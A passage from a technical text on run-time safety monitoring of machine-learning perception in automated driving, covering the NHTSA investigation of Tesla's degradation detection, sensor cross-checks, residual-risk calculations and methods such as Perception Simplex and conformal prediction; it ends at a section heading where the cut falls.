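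OOD detection also has mathematical limits. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in several settings, no learning method trained without examples of unusual inputs is guaranteed to approach the best possible OOD detector as it receives more training data. These settings include some in which ordinary and unusual inputs overlap.

The dark shape that is always a bush in one city but sometimes a person in another is an example of this overlap. An OOD detector has to accept or reject the shape wherever it appears, and we cannot tell from the first city's training data how often either choice would be wrong.

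Fang and colleagues also proved that OOD detection is learnable under certain conditions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, ordinary and unusual inputs do not overlap, and the family of detectors is flexible enough to draw almost any boundary between them. The number of possible camera images is finite, but it is far too large for this result to give a developer a practical training-set size. The theorems do not rule out a detector that works well against particular dangers, but a developer who claims that a detector will recognise anything unfamiliar has to explain what makes that possible.

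### Tesla's degradation detection system

A US investigation of Tesla concerns a sensor-health monitor in millions of cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver early enough to respond.

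NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one allegedly caused an injury. Tesla did not file its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024, and it began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

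On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, lists nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

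A warning immediately before a crash is of little use. If a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 45 mph and the driver takes two seconds to react, the car travels 40 m before braking begins and another 42 m before it stops, braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed. The warning therefore has to come at least four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. A monitor that warns only after the camera has lost the vehicle ahead may be too late.

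Tesla's own estimate is that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not necessarily prevented them. The estimate also suggests that the update would have made no difference in most of the crashes. When NHTSA opened its analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

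Nobody can calculate the monitor's detection rate from these crashes without knowing how often the cameras were impaired and how often the system gave a timely warning. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD in use, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

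The agency asked for much of the missing information on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests, several of them about the same quantities that determine the value of any monitor:

- For two versions of the monitor, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, Tesla has to give the thresholds, the numbers of correct and false alarms, and the numbers of failures missed and good conditions correctly accepted. It also has to say how many of the training and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust.
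- It has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, to alert the driver, and to disengage.
- For changes intended to reduce false braking in poor visibility, it has to describe any trade-offs, such as more missed detections.

NHTSA also asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested any tests of the effect on drivers. A less intrusive alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also take longer to notice a real one. The agency also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Without radar, FSD has no second kind of sensor that could detect a car hidden from the cameras by fog.

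NHTSA is also examining Tesla's public statements, because they affect what drivers expect. According to the agency's summary closing the preliminary evaluation, Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance from glare. In the July letter, NHTSA quoted posts by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asked whether such statements match the system's design and its performance in tests, and which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

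Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts, the changes to reduce false braking and the "Radar Saves Us" document. The answers about alarm counts and the yellow alert were still due on 12 August.

The answers may never become public. A year earlier, Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire response to a follow-up question, so the agency published none of it (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a Tesla hit a police car on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way. The agency's criticisms of the monitor are therefore preliminary, and it has not yet decided whether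 the system has a safety defect.

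## Monitors that check the perception output

A monitor can also check the list of objects that perception produces. If perception loses track of a vehicle, the monitor can detect the gap that the vehicle leaves in the list. A vehicle that perception never detected leaves nothing in the list to check, so the monitor needs another source that did detect it.

### The network's own uncertainty

A detector's confidence scores are useful to a monitor only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that raw softmax values are often too high. Developers can correct them by measuring how often detections with each score are right in the validation data, but the correction holds only on average. If one in seven detections with a score of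 0.9 is at night, these detections can be right 95% of the time by day and 60% by night, and the score still counts as calibrated.

An ensemble gives a second measure of uncertainty. The developer trains several networks for the same task, runs them all on each image, and treats disagreement as a warning. If four networks classify the road as empty and the fifth detects a pedestrian, the monitor flags a possible pedestrian whom a single network would probably have missed. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks by running one network repeatedly with different parts switched off at random.

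Neither method helps if every run misses the same person, because every run would also detect nothing on an empty road. Such shared misses may be common, since Gottschalk and colleagues found strongly correlated errors even in networks trained on separate data. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, and the approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

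### Rules about size and motion

A monitor can use plausibility rules to check the object list for entries that can't be right, such as a pedestrian 4 m tall or a car that has moved 10 m sideways in a tenth of a second, which would require a speed of 100 m/s. These rules can reveal false objects, large errors in size or position, and some wrong classes. An engineer can read and test each rule without knowing how the network works.

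The monitor cannot catch errors that produce a believable object, such as a pedestrian placed 2 m too far to the left or a post that the software mistakes for someone standing still. It also cannot detect that the software has missed a person, because there is no entry whose height or speed it could check. Tighter limits catch more errors but also reject unusual people. For example, with a height limit of 2.2 m, a child on a parent's shoulders triggers an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues note that monitors built on application-specific knowledge seem to raise more false alarms than other kinds.

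### Consistency over time

Other rules compare successive outputs. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives an example from earlier work: if the software classes an object as a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it must still do so with a confidence above 0.6 in each of the next five frames. If Uber had applied such a rule to every class at ten frames a second, and the confidence scores were high enough, the software would have broken the rule 5.2 seconds before the Tempe impact, when it changed Herzberg's class from vehicle to other after only 0.4 seconds.

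Another useful rule is that an object may not vanish unless it leaves the sensor's field of view. This rule can reveal a lost track, but it needs an exception for objects that become hidden, such as a person who walks behind a parked van. The exception works only if perception has located the van correctly.

Consistency rules cannot reveal an error that stays the same. If Uber's software had classed Herzberg as a vehicle throughout, its output would not have violated any rule about changing classes, and the prediction software would still have predicted that she would follow her lane. An object that perception never detects also produces no inconsistency.

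These rules need a list of objects, which an end-to-end system may not produce. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead applies temporal rules to embeddings. An embedding is the series of numbers that a trained network produces from an image. The engineer supplies reference images of a state to reach or avoid, and the monitor measures the distance between the current embedding and the embeddings of those images. A rule might require that the distance never falls below a threshold, or that the system reaches one state before another.

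In a simple simulated navigation task, the monitor recognised 83% of the moments when the robot was at its goal, and 87% of its reports were correct. A more cautious threshold changed these figures to 93% and 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor got the order of the steps right in four of five episodes and failed in one where the embeddings of different steps were too similar. Kapoor and colleagues did not test road driving, where a distant pedestrian might hardly change the embedding.

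### The camera reports nothing and the lidar reports an obstacle

A monitor can reveal a complete miss by comparing sensors. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 45 mph when lidar returns form a person-sized cluster in its lane 40 m ahead, but the camera's detector finds nothing there. The vehicle needs 42 m to stop within Uber's braking limits, so it is already too close to stop in time without exceeding them.

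To compare the sensors fairly, the monitor must first check that both cover that spot and that both measurements are recent. Even then, the disagreement alone does not show whether the camera's detector has missed a person or the lidar has picked up something harmless, such as steam from a manhole.

How often each kind of error occurs is a better guide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle meets one pedestrian an hour in its lane, the camera misses one in 1,000 of them, the lidar detects them all, and the lidar also reports a false obstacle once every ten hours. In 10,000 hours, the two sensors will give conflicting results for 10 real people and 1,000 false obstacles. A monitor that always uses the camera's result will miss all 10 people, while one that always uses the lidar's will brake hard unnecessarily once every ten hours. Ferreira and colleagues consider stopping for everything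 a laser detects too conservative because it would reduce availability too much.

Radar can help separate the two cases. If it responds to 80% of the people and 5% of the false obstacles, it confirms 8 people and 50 false obstacles. Confirmation therefore raises the chance that an obstacle is a person from 1% to 14%. Braking only after confirmation prevents 950 of the 1,000 false stops, but the vehicle does not brake for the other two people.

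The monitor could also wait for more frames, since steam may disperse but a person will not. Waiting half a second uses up 10 m and leaves 30 m, and stopping at 7 m/s² would then take 29 m even if braking began instantly. If the vehicle brakes gently at 3 m/s² during that half second, it then needs about 25 m to stop. Braking gently therefore leaves time to find out which sensor is right, but it also causes many small, unnecessary slowdowns.

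### How many faults a set of checks can locate

In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) analyse such comparisons using a theory first developed for computers whose processors test one another. Each perception module is a point in a graph, and an arrow from one module to another means that the first tests the second by checking whether their outputs agree. A working module gives correct test results, but a faulty one may give any result. The monitor must identify the faulty modules from the pattern of passes and failures alone.

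A graph of n modules is t-diagnosable if the monitor can always identify every faulty module as long as there are no more than t of them. This is possible only if all three of these conditions hold:

- n is at least 2t + 1.
- At least t other modules test each module.
- For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

With two modules, t is 0, so a disagreement between a camera and a lidar shows that there is a fault but not which sensor has it. Three modules that all test one another can locate one fault. The next table applies this to cases where one or more sensors miss a person in the road.

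| Who misses the person | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| All three | Agree | Agree | Agree |

When only one sensor misses a person, the pattern of disagreement among the sensors depends on which one it was. But when the camera and lidar both miss the person, the pattern is the same as when only the radar misses them, so a majority vote discards the radar, which was right. If all three miss the person, the monitor detects no fault. The guarantee therefore depends on how many sensors fail together. Joint failures also limit how much redundancy can reduce the testing needed.

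The number of faults a monitor can locate depends on which modules test each other as well as on how many modules there are. Antonante and colleagues give the example of five modules in a ring, each testing the next. Five modules are enough to locate two faults, but this ring can locate only one because each module has only one tester. By their theorem, if each module tested the next two, the monitor could locate two faults without additional sensors.

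### Tests on a simulated driving stack

The 2022 paper extends the theory to different kinds of fault and to unreliable tests. Antonante and colleagues applied it to Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. They monitored four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that fuses their results. Every 0.3 seconds, 18 tests compared the modules' outputs in pairs to find missed or false objects, wrong positions and wrong classes.

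The test for missed and false objects compares the number of objects each source reports near the road, counting only those that both should be able to detect, and fails if the counts differ. If the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a false object elsewhere, the counts match and the test passes. The position test may still fail, because it pairs the pedestrian with the false object and finds them far apart, but the monitor would then report the wrong kind of fault. The position test also allows differences of up to 2.5 m, whereas the specimen claim treats an error of more than 0.5 m as dangerous if it lasts.

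How many faults this arrangement is sure to identify depends on the reliability of the tests:

| Behaviour of each test | Faults the monitor can always identify |
|---|---|
| Fails whenever any fault it checks for is present | 5 |
| May pass if all the faults it checks for are present | 3 |
| May pass if any of them is present | 0 |

Antonante and colleagues say that the last kind of test is the easiest to build, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to show that their tests are better than this kind.

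They also tried a factor graph, a probabilistic method that needs no such guarantee. It learns from labelled examples how often each fault occurs and how often each test is wrong, then looks for the most probable combination of faults given the test results. They compared it with two simple rules in ten difficult scenarios, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road.

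| Method | Correct about individual faults | Correct about whether there is any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Blame the less reliable module in each failed test | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame both modules in each failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was slightly better at locating faults but worse at detecting that something was wrong, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A simple rule may therefore work better for a monitor that only has to slow the vehicle down. The 93.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the possible faults are absent most of the time and a monitor can score well while reporting few of them. The factor graph's reported recall was 67%, so it missed a third of the faults, and its reported precision was 85%. The test set had only 165 samples, drawn from the same ten scenarios as the training data.

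In a separate scenario not used in training, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 m/s, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the deer came back into the radar's view. A vehicle that resumed its speed whenever the alarm stopped would have accelerated towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the monitor could treat an object that has just left one sensor's view as probably still there.

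They repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather. The alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms. This is good evidence that the warning can come early enough in this situation, but weak evidence about false alarms in general. A monitor that raised a false alarm in a quarter of such runs would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in ten.

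### The Connected Dependability Cage

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany built a monitor that acts when sensors give conflicting results. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, and *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller design.

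The monitor compares camera and lidar outputs only within a safety zone around the vehicle. The zone grows with speed and braking distance and bends with the steering angle. The two sensors have different ranges and fields of view, so comparing every object would produce constant, harmless mismatches. Inside the zone, the monitor compares each object's class, distance and size in the camera and lidar object lists, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than the limits from a hazard analysis.

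The 2026 design has several levels of response. If several learned models are running and one disagrees with the majority, a voter excludes it and the vehicle continues with the others. If a separate out-of-distribution detector flags the scene as unfamiliar, the vehicle switches to a simpler program that groups lidar points and matches them to basic shapes, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The vehicle then continues under restrictions or comes to a controlled stop. In a degraded mode with a lower top speed, the safety zone can shrink to its inner part. A remote operator can also change the driving mode, order an emergency stop or take over driving.

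The tests so far cover little of this. In 2024, Aslam and colleagues used a stationary one-eighth-scale model car and a wooden dummy that the lidar-based network detected but the camera-based network missed. The monitor correctly reported the disagreement only when the dummy stood inside the zone. In a third test, both networks detected a traffic light, and the monitor classified their outputs as consistent.

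Both networks took their distances from the same lidar camera, so an error in those distances could have affected both lists without causing a disagreement. The program also treats two empty lists as consistent, so if both networks miss a person inside the zone, the operator's screen shows the same green light as for an empty road.

For their 2026 paper, Aslam and colleagues drove a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot towards a box with a poster of a car on it. The camera model reported a truck, the lidar model recognised no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop when the box entered the safety zone. With only two models, the monitor could not use a majority vote to choose between them, so stopping was the sensible response.

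In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The out-of-distribution detector flagged the unusual posture, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the perception model on that recording, the model recognised the person and the detector no longer raised an alarm. The test shows that the recording and retraining process works, but not that the model would recognise other people lying on other roads.

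Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no rates of missed faults or false alarms. They tested the two monitors separately and did not test the switch to the simpler lidar program. The person lying down would have been a hard case for that program too, because someone lying flat is not shaped like an upright cylinder.

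## What a run-time monitor can and cannot guarantee

A car that stops for a poster in a parking lot shows that a monitor can work. For a safety case, the developer also has to calculate how much risk remains with the monitor running. That risk consists of failures that raise no alarm, failures that raise an alarm but are followed by a late or ineffective fallback, and harm from unneeded fallbacks.

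### Adding up the remaining risk

Suppose perception fails dangerously in a share p of encounters, and the monitor raises an alarm for a share s of these failures. After such an alarm, the fallback fails or comes too late with probability r. The vehicle also makes u unneeded fallbacks per encounter, each of which causes harm with probability h. If every failure without a successful fallback ends in harm, the rate of harm per encounter is

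p(1 − s) + psr + uh

If p is 10⁻³, a monitor that catches 95% of failures reduces the first term to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If it catches only half of the failures that occur in operation, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times higher. The table adds the other two terms, assuming that 5% of fallbacks fail, that the vehicle makes one unneeded fallback per 1,000 encounters, and that 1% of unneeded fallbacks cause harm.

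| Cases of harm per 100,000 encounters | Monitor catches 95% | Monitor catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Failure without an alarm | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Alarm, but the fallback fails | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Unneeded fallback | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.8 | 53.5 |

Without a monitor, the total would be 100, so the better monitor reduces harm by a factor of about nine. Calculating the reduction from its detection rate alone would give a factor of twenty.

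Improving perception reduces the first two terms but not the third. Once perception fails in fewer than about one in 90,000 encounters, the better monitor causes more harm through unneeded fallbacks than it prevents. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes a measure called safety gain, which compares the system with and without its monitor and is negative in such a case.

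The sum also treats all harm as equally serious, although a rear-end collision caused by needless braking is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the severity of its consequences before adding the results. They also point out that only the risk from missed dangers depends on how often danger arises. A monitor can brake needlessly at any time, even when nobody is near the road.

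### Detecting, deciding and braking

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can still act on it. For an obstacle standing in the road, the vehicle stops in time if

v(t₁ + t₂) + b ≤ d

where v is its speed, t₁ the time until the alarm, t₂ the time from the alarm until the brakes respond, b the braking distance and d the distance to the obstacle when perception fails. At 45 mph, with the 42 m of braking distance from the Tempe example, the specimen claim's range of 60 m leaves 18 m, or 0.9 seconds, for everything before braking.

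Suppose the monitor waits for three frames at ten frames a second, then needs 0.1 seconds to compare the sensors, and the planner needs another 0.1 seconds to respond. The vehicle covers 10 m in that half second and can stop with 8 m to spare. If perception loses the pedestrian at 50 m instead, the vehicle needs 2 m more than it has to stop. A test that counts every alarm as a success would still count this one.

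The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. A second sensor can replace a broken one, but Ferreira and colleagues advise against relying on a better classification when the object belongs to a class the network does not know. In that case, the vehicle should slow down or steer clear of the object without knowing what it is.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish reactive from proactive methods. A reactive method starts a fallback after the vehicle has observed or reliably inferred a problem, so it does nothing about a failure that raises no alarm. A proactive method chooses a path that stays safe under several possibilities until the vehicle can tell which is true. For example, a vehicle approaching a crosswalk hidden by a parked van can slow to 30 mph in case someone steps out. It can then stop in little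 more than half the distance it would need at 45 mph, whether or not the monitor works. However, this slows the journey at every parked van, and it works only if the developer anticipated the possibility.

Measures to prevent false alarms can also block real ones. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power from two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, while other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent component monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers still counted as healthy although its commands no longer reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers chose this rule to prevent false alarms, which was also Uber's reason for suppressing braking for one second.

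### The detection rate belongs to a pair of systems

In the formula, s is the share of the perception system's failures that trigger an alarm. It can change even if the monitor stays the same, because it depends on which failures occur. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of failures caused by glare but only 2% of failures to detect people in dark coats. If glare causes 97% of the failures in the developer's test and dark coats cause the rest, the monitor catches 95% overall. If the two kinds of failure are equally common in operation, it catches 50%.

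Retraining the perception system can change the mix in the same way. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this by training a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saving it at five stages. Their monitor used lidar and conventional software to find obstacles and brake. They ran each version of the network through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then repeated the recorded actions and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The table gives the results with twice the usual number of other vehicles.

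| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

From stage 2 to stage 5, the network's crash rate fell by 26% without the monitor but rose by 18% with it. The same reversal occurred in all four traffic conditions, with increases of 4% to 18% when the monitor was used. Someone who assumed that the monitor prevented the same proportion of crashes at stage 5 as at stage 2 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km at stage 5, but the simulation produced 0.174.

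Retraining a perception system can reduce its total failures but increase the number its monitor misses. Suppose the system fails 1,000 times in a million encounters. The monitor catches 99% of the 900 easy failures and 10% of the 100 hard ones, so it misses 99. Retraining then removes 800 easy failures but adds 20 hard ones. The system now fails only 220 times in a million encounters, but if the monitor's catch rates stay the same, it misses 109 of those failures, up from 99.

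The simulated car crashed every kilometre or two, and the set-up did not allow the monitor to cause crashes. The network also controlled the whole drive, so the monitor checked its actions rather than a list of objects. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that such reversals can happen and make no claim about how common they are. Because they can happen, a developer cannot rely on measuring the monitor's miss rate once and multiplying it by the failure rate of each new perception system.

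Developers therefore have to measure the monitor again after each perception update. For open-loop tests, they can run the monitor and the updated perception system on old recordings. As with redundant sensors, measuring the two separately does not reduce the amount of data needed. Showing that the first term of the formula is at most one in 10 million takes about 30 million encounters, as many as testing the complete system directly.

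### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand (a situation that calls for a shutdown). The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

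Two complex channels may find the same demands hard, so assessors have to estimate how strongly their failures are correlated, as with redundant sensors.

A very simple channel allows a different kind of claim. Littlewood and Rushby call it perfect if it will never fail in the way that matters, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and q_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument then has three steps:

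1. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. B's perfection is a fixed property of its design. If we already know p_A and q_B, a failure of A on one demand tells us nothing more about it.

The probability that both fail is therefore at most p_A × q_B, with no correlation to estimate.

Assessors do not know p_A and q_B exactly, and a shared mistake, such as the designers misunderstanding what the system has to do, could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such mistakes, which gives a bound of C + P_A × P_B, where the capital letters stand for the assessors' estimates. With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even if both channels were far better, it could not fall below C, which here is 100 times the specimen claim's limit of one failure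 in 10 million encounters.

The argument is hard to apply to perception because a pedestrian detector is almost certainly imperfect. A single person whom the monitor cannot detect makes q_B equal to 1, and the bound is then no better than the failure rate of the main channel. Littlewood and Rushby say that even one failure in the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection. To use their result, a developer must find a much narrower task that a simple monitor might perform without ever failing.

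### Verified obstacle detection

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a task, which is detecting that something solid is in the way. Of the four investigated fatal crashes it lists, one is the Tempe crash, and in the other three the vehicle had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. The proposed design leaves normal driving to neural networks and adds a safety layer that checks the lidar data for missed obstacles and intervenes if one could cause a collision.

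The safety layer does not classify objects. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a vehicle can avoid all obstacles if it knows the total area they occupy, without knowing which obstacle is which. It needs an object's height only to decide whether the vehicle can pass underneath. This leaves a task simple enough for Depth Clustering, an existing geometric program that separates lidar points on the ground from those on obstacles and groups the latter. Engineers can analyse its rules and work out which obstacles it must detect. In a simplified example, the condition is

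y ≥ ax + c

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and c depend on the lidar.

Suppose a is 0.01 and c is 0.1 m. The program then detects a standing adult 1.7 m tall at up to 160 m, but detects a person lying on the road, 0.3 m high, only at up to 20 m. If the vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay for processing and the build-up of braking force, it can stop within 20 m only from about 25 mph or less. At 45 mph it needs 49 m, and at that distance the guarantee covers only obstacles at least 0.6 m high. The developer must either lower the speed limit or exclude low obstacles from the claim.

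Computation is fast enough for run-time monitoring. Depth Clustering processes about 170,000 lidar points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer. A vehicle at 45 mph moves 0.8 m in that time.

The guarantee holds only under stated physical constraints, and Bansal and colleagues also assume that data always arrive on time and intact. It covers only missed obstacles, so the developer still has to measure how often the safety layer brakes for something harmless. Some of this unnecessary braking comes from uncertainty about where an object will go. A vehicle braking from 45 mph takes almost four seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can walk about 6 m in that time. A monitor that allowed for every possible movement would brake for nearly everyone on the pavement.

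### An error margin that holds on average

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a margin around the output of any model, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. Suppose a developer wants to draw a circle around each detected pedestrian that contains her true position 99% of the time. The developer runs the perception system on n labelled pedestrians that were not in the training data, sorts the position errors from smallest to largest, and takes the error in place

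k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the radius. Here α is the permitted share of failures, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 pedestrians and an α of 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 m, the vehicle treats each new pedestrian as being anywhere within 0.8 m of her estimated position.

The guarantee requires the new pedestrian to be exchangeable with the 999 others, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 errors are equally likely. Her error is then equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it is among the 990 smallest is at least 99%.

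Like the calibration of confidence scores, this holds only on average over all pedestrians, so the circle may be wrong much more often at night. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 pedestrians, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 98.3% to 99.5%.

If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no estimated position to draw a circle around. The developer can count each miss as an infinite error, but if the detector misses ten of the 999 pedestrians in the calibration set, the 990th smallest error, which sets the radius, is infinite and the circle covers every possible position. For a failure rate of one in 10 million, the radius is infinite even without any misses unless the calibration set contains about 10 million pedestrians.

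Exchangeability fails when the operating data come from a different distribution than the calibration data. Yun and Azizan (2025) point out in *ATOM-CBF* that safety methods based on conformal prediction share this weakness with other methods that derive error limits from familiar data. For example, a margin calibrated in dry weather cannot be relied on when it first snows.

### Correcting perception with a learned contract

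A fixed margin doesn't account for how perception errors vary with the situation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes these errors with a perception contract. For each true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, the contract gives the set of outputs that perception might produce. While driving, the vehicle knows only the output, so the method uses the contract in reverse to find the states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were true. If the detector reports a car 30 m ahead and the contract allows true distances of 22 to 33 m, the vehicle brakes as it would for a car at 22 m.

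Miao and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe if three conditions hold. The controller must be safe when it knows the true state. Any action that is safe in a more dangerous state must also be safe in a less dangerous one. Finally, perception must conform to the contract, which means that the true state is always in the set.

The set was learned from 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs, collected in three hours of simulated driving. The method was tested on a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three steering methods.

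| Outcome | Scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Safe with true states | 54 |
| Safe with learned perception | 9 |
| Unsafe with learned perception | 45 |
| Unsafe, then safe with the correction | 33 |
| Still unsafe with the correction | 12 |

The nine safe scenarios were those in clear weather. The other five kinds of weather combined fog and rain and were deliberately extreme, so the 45 unsafe scenarios out of 54 don't show how often such a car would fail in traffic. In the 33 recovered scenarios, drives with the correction were on average only 2.8% longer than drives using the true states.

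In all 12 remaining scenarios, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state was outside the set. These cases do not contradict the theorem, which applies only if the true state is in the set at every moment. On test data, it was in the set 91.2% of the time. Some of the 33 recovered drives may also have broken the contract without harm, so the recoveries are better read as good test results than as applications of the theorem.

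The outcome also varied with the steering method. Each method had 15 unsafe scenarios, and the correction recovered all 15 with one method, 12 with another and six with the third. The detector and the weather stayed the same, but the three methods steered the car into different positions. A developer who changes the planner must therefore retest the contract, even if perception has not changed.

### Inputs unlike the calibration data

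Zheng and colleagues observe that researchers usually have formal guarantees for physical hazards but rely on tests for unfamiliar inputs. ATOM-CBF belongs to the second kind. It uses a safety filter, which changes the planner's command as little as possible to keep the vehicle in a safe state, and adjusts the filter's margin to the uncertainty of the perception network:

margin = φ × uncertainty

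The uncertainty score can come from disagreement within an ensemble of networks. The developer calculates φ on familiar data as the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score, after removing outliers. The margin is φ times the uncertainty score, so if φ is 2 m and the score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the margin grows from 0.2 m to 1 m.

Yun and Azizan tested the method in simulation on a small racing car with lidar and a four-legged robot with a camera. They report that it kept both safe on unfamiliar inputs and describe this as empirical assurance. The formula works only if the uncertainty rises at least in proportion to the error, so the margin stays too small when all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake.

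### Which assumptions the vehicle can check

| Method | What it provides | Main assumption | Can the vehicle check it while driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex channel with a possibly perfect one | An upper limit on the probability that both fail | The estimates of imperfection and of shared causes are sound | No. A failure can refute them, but a clean record cannot confirm them |
| Conformal prediction | An error margin that is right in a chosen share of cases on average | Operating and calibration data are exchangeable | Only in part. Comparing inputs can reveal a large difference but cannot rule out a small one |
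| Perception Simplex | Detection of every obstacle above a certain height at a given distance | The lidar, the obstacle and the data links stay within the stated limits | Only in part. The vehicle can check its speed, its delays and some sensor faults, but not the height of an obstacle it has not detected |
| Perception correction | The vehicle stays in its safe states | The true state is always in the set given by the contract | No. The vehicle does not know the true state |
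| ATOM-CBF | Good results in simulation on unfamiliar inputs, without a formal guarantee | Uncertainty rises at least as fast as error | No. The vehicle does not know the error |

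## How the evidence is combined in published safety cases

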